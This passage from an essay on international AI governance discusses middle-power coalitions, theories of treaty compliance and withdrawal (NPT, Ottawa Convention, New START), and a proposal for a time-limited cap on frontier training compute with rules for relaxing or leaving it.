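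Middle powers can do more on matters where their participation is useful even without the leading powers. Twenty governments that report incidents to one another learn something even if nobody else joins. Middle powers can also agree on methods for testing models and require companies to use those methods as a condition of selling in their markets. When a crisis or a change of government makes the leading powers more willing to take part, they would have a tested procedure to adopt, much as the IAEA's guidelines were ready when Chernobyl happened.

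A few middle powers also have direct influence over frontier development through the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply much of the other chipmaking equipment and materials. The Netherlands signed both declarations, and Japan signed the one in Paris. Both countries could in principle make exports conditional on safety commitments, but they rely on the United States for their defence and have so far used export controls mainly to support American policy towards China. They therefore have much less influence over Washington than their share of the supply chain suggests.

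The coalition also takes a risk by going first. Governments that do not build frontier models may write rules that are easy for themselves and unacceptable to those that do, and the leading powers may then start again with their own text, as the superpowers did in 1967. The middle powers could reduce this risk by settling practical details that Washington and Beijing have left open, most urgently what counts as a serious incident. The Paris signatories have pledged to work towards common categories, while the two powers have a channel but no published definition. If the Paris group soon produced a workable definition, American and Chinese officials could use it without joining anything.

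## Why states keep or leave agreements

A government that signs an agreement on AI may later break or leave it, or may keep it by doing only what it would have done anyway. A state complies when it does what it promised, but the agreement has an effect only if the state behaves differently because of it. Russia complied with its Kyoto target without effort because its emissions had already fallen well below the limit. A country that promised to halve its emissions but cut them by only 30 per cent would be in breach, though its promise might have had a large effect.

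Even full compliance with an agreement may not solve the problem it addresses. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the international whaling convention, whose members kept to quotas so high that the whale population crashed.

### Do states comply because little is required of them?

Chayes and Chayes, two American lawyers, assume that states generally intend to keep their treaties. They don't claim to have proved this, and they doubt that anyone could measure overall compliance, which would require weighing, for example, Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they think the assumption is plausible because governments need not sign treaties that go against their interests, officials find it easier to follow an existing rule than to keep recalculating whether a breach would benefit the state,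 and most officials feel some duty to obey the law.

Chayes and Chayes attribute most treaty violations to vague wording, a government's lack of money or staff, or economic changes that take years to make, rather than to bad faith. In these cases, clearer rules and practical help work better than sanctions, which are costly and hard to organise. The same would probably be true of a treaty on reporting AI incidents, because most of the countries that the World Internet Conference assessed lack stable arrangements for such reports and would at first be unable to comply.

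Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that compliance may also be high because governments choose undemanding treaties. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

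Downs and colleagues therefore look at an agreement's depth, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their numerical example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. Both would gain from a mutual cut, but each would gain more by cheating. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 per cent can survive if each country expects two rounds of retaliation for cheating. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as cuts deepen.

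Much of the historical record fits this argument. SALT II, the American and Soviet agreement of 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons it covered grow by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly as both sides already planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much more ambitious, and its members often broke it. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one were each about 20 per cent larger than announced, and it is hard to explain differences that large by vague wording in the treaty. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for a country that broke the rules to block retaliation.

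The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 START treaty are exceptions, because they required real cuts without setting penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have done without the treaties. They also regard the Montreal Protocol as shallow, because most of the emissions cuts came before ratification. Dugoua later found that the protocol greatly increased research on substitutes, which suggests that Downs and colleagues underestimated it.

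The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Chayes and Chayes also write that if breaches are widespread, the original bargain probably did not suit the states bound by it. Their approach is a good guide to incident reporting, where a state gains little by cheating. But a limit on frontier training would be one of the deepest agreements ever made, and technical help would not deter a government that expected to gain a decisive lead by breaking it.

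### The selection effect

States that join an agreement are often those that would have done what it requires anyway. Political scientists call this the selection effect, and their most careful debate about it concerns a rule of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that accepting Article VIII made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

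Von Stein (2005) argues in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that such comparisons have the same flaw as a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. The IMF usually urged countries to sign only after they had removed their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in the last few years before signing. Governments that believed in open markets were also more likely to sign and to comply, and researchers cannot observe that belief directly. Using a statistical model designed to account for such hidden causes, von Stein concluded that the commitment itself had little effect.

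Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that the new estimate was 13 percentage points and that much of the drop came from other changes in the model, especially how it handled time. They also argued that a treaty can both select its members and restrain them. If a government removes its restrictions so that it can sign, its early compliance is arguably part of the treaty's effect.

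Simmons and Hopkins then paired countries that signed with similar countries that did not, matching them on their past restrictions and on signs of commitment to open markets. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by about 24 percentage points, with a margin of error running from 4 to 43 points. Only about two-thirds of the signatories had good matches, and matching can't account for unmeasured differences between countries. The size of the effect remains uncertain, but Simmons and Hopkins are more persuasive in arguing that signing can restrain states even if those already inclined to comply are more likely to sign.

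### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevent proliferation?

Selection is an even harder problem with nuclear weapons, because governments hide their intentions. A country that never wanted the bomb would gladly join the NPT for the civilian technology, while one that wanted it might join only under pressure from its allies. Both would publicly deny any interest in nuclear weapons. Of 13 statistical studies listed in *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a review from the Washington think tank CSIS, six found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

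Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful of these attempts in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, based on its known circumstances, and then compared members with non-members that had seemed about as likely to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in any year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member.

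CSIS considers this strong evidence but not proof. Few countries have ever sought the bomb, and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change these studies' results. The comparison also depends on how well the model measures each government's desire for nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, which is reassuring, but a secret desire for the bomb could be such a factor. South Korea was already a member when American threats made it give up its plutonium plant, so some of the apparent effect of membership may come from American pressure.

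### How governments kept their AI summit pledges

Governments have mostly kept the summit promises on AI that required little of them.

| Pledge | Summit | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meet again in 2024 | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul summit in May 2024 |
| Build a shared scientific understanding | Bletchley, 2023 | An interim report in 2024 and full reports in 2025 and 2026 |
| Support a research network | Bletchley, 2023 | Government institutes formed a network in 2024 and ran joint tests |
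| Develop risk-based policies | Bletchley, 2023 | Mixed: the EU passed a law, but the United States revoked its main order |
| Define thresholds for severe risk | Seoul, 2024 | Missed the deadline of the Paris summit in February 2025 |

The scientific report is the most likely to be a real effect of the Bletchley summit, because no group of governments was producing anything like it before. The EU's AI Act is much less likely to be one. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than two years before the summit, so the EU kept its Bletchley promise largely by continuing what it was already doing.

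The missing thresholds would have been the most demanding of these pledges, because a government that had defined an unacceptable level of risk would have faced pressure to act when a model reached that level. Downs and colleagues would expect governments to avoid such a demanding commitment. But the science was also immature, which is closer to the kind of explanation Chayes and Chayes favour.

Vague wording has caused at least one dispute over the promises companies made in Seoul. According to *Time*, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in August 2025 of breaking these promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping them.

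President Trump was able to revoke Biden's order on safety tests without withdrawing from the Bletchley Declaration, because its signatories had promised only policies that suited their national circumstances. A government that changes its mind about a binding treaty has to act more visibly, for example by withdrawing.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 at the urging of the Soviet Union, which promised it power reactors but never delivered them. In March 1993, after inspectors asked to see two suspicious sites, North Korea gave the three months' notice of withdrawal that the treaty requires. American diplomats used the time to negotiate, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors.

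That bargain collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal, claiming that it had to give only one more day's notice because it had given the rest in 1993. Finke notes that it blamed American hostility and an IAEA resolution. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and many other members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

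North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, when it no longer expected to do better inside the treaty than outside. The Soviet and American rewards for membership had disappeared, and its fear of the United States had grown. The treaty's notice period had helped in 1993, when North Korea first announced its withdrawal, because the United States had something to offer. In 2003 it gave diplomats almost no time. North Korea traded little with the states that objected most and allowed no domestic opposition, so neither reputation nor domestic politics deterred it from leaving.

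### Five departures from the landmine treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes these as the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries border Russia and said they were leaving because of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

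The states that left the Ottawa Convention did so because their estimate of the military value of anti-personnel mines had changed. Russia had never joined the treaty, so no rival had broken a promise to them. They could accept a ban that did not bind Russia while an invasion seemed unlikely. In *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, Finland's Foreign Ministry attributes the decision to the country's defence needs in a worse security environment, while stressing that Finland still supports the treaty's humanitarian aims.

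The Ottawa Treaty requires six months' notice to withdraw, and a state that is at war when the notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. This rule may have led states to leave sooner, because a government that fears an invasion has to leave before one begins. Ukraine was already at war, so it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension.

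Domestic opposition did little to delay withdrawals from the Ottawa Treaty. Lithuania's parliament voted to leave in May 2025, and the government gave notice the next month. Finland's parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. The governments cared enough about their reputations to defend the decision on humanitarian as well as military grounds, but leaving together made withdrawal easier. Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* reports that the Baltic states coordinated their decision and announced it in spring 2025.

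A more practical obstacle was that members had destroyed their stocks of mines. Lithuania planned to start making new ones with Finland in early 2026, according to Brussels Signal (2025). Having to replace destroyed weapons can therefore delay a state even after it is legally free to rearm.

### The end of New START

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Neither side had to withdraw for it to end, because the treaty had a ten-year term and allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two presidents had used in 2021.

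The United States and Russia had lost assurance of each other's compliance with New START long before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, alleging that the United States was not complying. President Putin later offered to respect the main limits for another year, but President Trump did not accept. Trump wanted a new arrangement that would include China, which is rapidly expanding its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. A limit shared only with Russia had become less attractive to the United States because China was catching up.

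An expiry date makes an agreement easy to leave, because a government that wants to be free of the limits only has to wait. Waiting breaks no promise, so it risks less damage to the government's reputation, and it needs no vote at home. Supporters of the limits have to secure a new agreement. A replacement treaty would have required negotiations with Russia and approval by two-thirds of the US Senate.

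### When should a limit on AI end?

Most proposals to limit frontier AI treat the limit as temporary, but few specify when it should be lifted. Finke examined eight earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement, and found none that set conditions for declaring its task complete. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave before the task is complete.

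In a July 2026 proposal, Finke assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train a model, and that they can't switch off one another's data centres. Finke argues that the agreement should last until the world is prepared for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. Members would then raise the cap in steps. Finke rates seven possible conditions for raising the cap or ending the agreement by four criteria, in descending order of importance: how accurately the condition tracks the danger, how much sovereignty it leaves to members, how easily they can verify it, and whether it has worked in earlier agreements.

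| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a member withdraw | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
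| Conditions chosen later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Progress in preparedness is the only condition with a high rating for accuracy, but researchers don't agree on how to measure it. Finke describes one company's test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get around a model's safeguards, and none found a method that produced harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the company opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the first test would have done so too early.

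A period without incidents is easier to observe, but it provides little evidence about models more powerful than those in use. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents on purpose.

Finke therefore recommends combining a fixed term with a right to withdraw. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

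The ratings are Finke's own judgements, and Finke orders the criteria on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would care more about sovereignty and precedent. Today's American administration would probably prefer a simple expiry date, which Finke rates low on accuracy because AI developers could spend the final months preparing to race again.

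### Rules that can keep up with the technology

The Council of Europe's AI convention is still not in force about five years after a committee outlined it. At the pace that the UN's scientific panel cited, the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete would become between 380 and 33,000 times longer in five years.

Finke discusses when to raise the cap on computing and accepts that a fixed cap would not stop progress altogether. But the members might first have to lower the cap. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds a year, the members would have to lower the cap to 1/243 of its original level over five years to keep models from becoming more capable.

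Formal amendments are too slow for adjusting a computing cap, since each member has to ratify them and a dissatisfied member can hold out. Chayes and Chayes describe treaties that put technical details in an annex that members can change by vote. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, members can vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on its list, and the change binds them all. Adding a chemical takes a formal amendment. An AI agreement could likewise let members change its computing cap by vote and save amendments for larger changes, such as new restrictions on research.

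The United States and China would be very unlikely to let other members outvote them on the cap, and if each had a veto, either could block a cut. The drafters could instead make the cap fall automatically every year unless members voted to stop it. Members could then use regular review meetings to relax the rules, and a deadlock would leave the limit in place. If the agreement had an expiry date, a deadlock would end the limit, as it did with New START.

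### The price of an easy exit

Governments are more willing to join an agreement if they can leave it, particularly when they expect their view of the danger to change. Finke also argues that a state with no legal way out is more likely to break the rules. But a state that can leave easily gives its rivals less reason to rely on its promise. In the two-state example with a 15 per cent risk of disaster, a state gains by leaving if it can keep more than about 37 per cent of the advantage of racing alone before its rival catches up.

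The notice period should therefore depend on how quickly the other members can respond. Finke settled on four months mainly because a country outside the agreement might start building a large data centre, and the fastest such project took about that long. Four months is fairly short, as 72 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods. It protects members from one another only if the departing state can't prepare in secret before giving notice. A government that had spent a year improving its algorithms and gathering chips could still have much of its lead when the four months ended.

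Requiring a state to give a good reason for withdrawing adds little protection. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed withdrawal only if extraordinary events had jeopardised a country's supreme interests. When President George W. Bush announced the US withdrawal in 2001, he cited the danger from terrorists and hostile states, and Russia had no way to overrule that judgement. Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause if every country capable of building frontier AI had joined, but includes one because an outsider might catch up. China's nuclear build-up posed a similar problem for New START.

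Physical obstacles to leaving might be more dependable than legal ones. If members jointly held the digital keys to one another's large data centres, a possibility Finke mentions but does not assume, a departing state could not restart its training runs at will. But the same keys would let rivals shut down computing that the state's hospitals and banks relied on, so a government would need strong guarantees about how the keys would be used before it agreed to share them.
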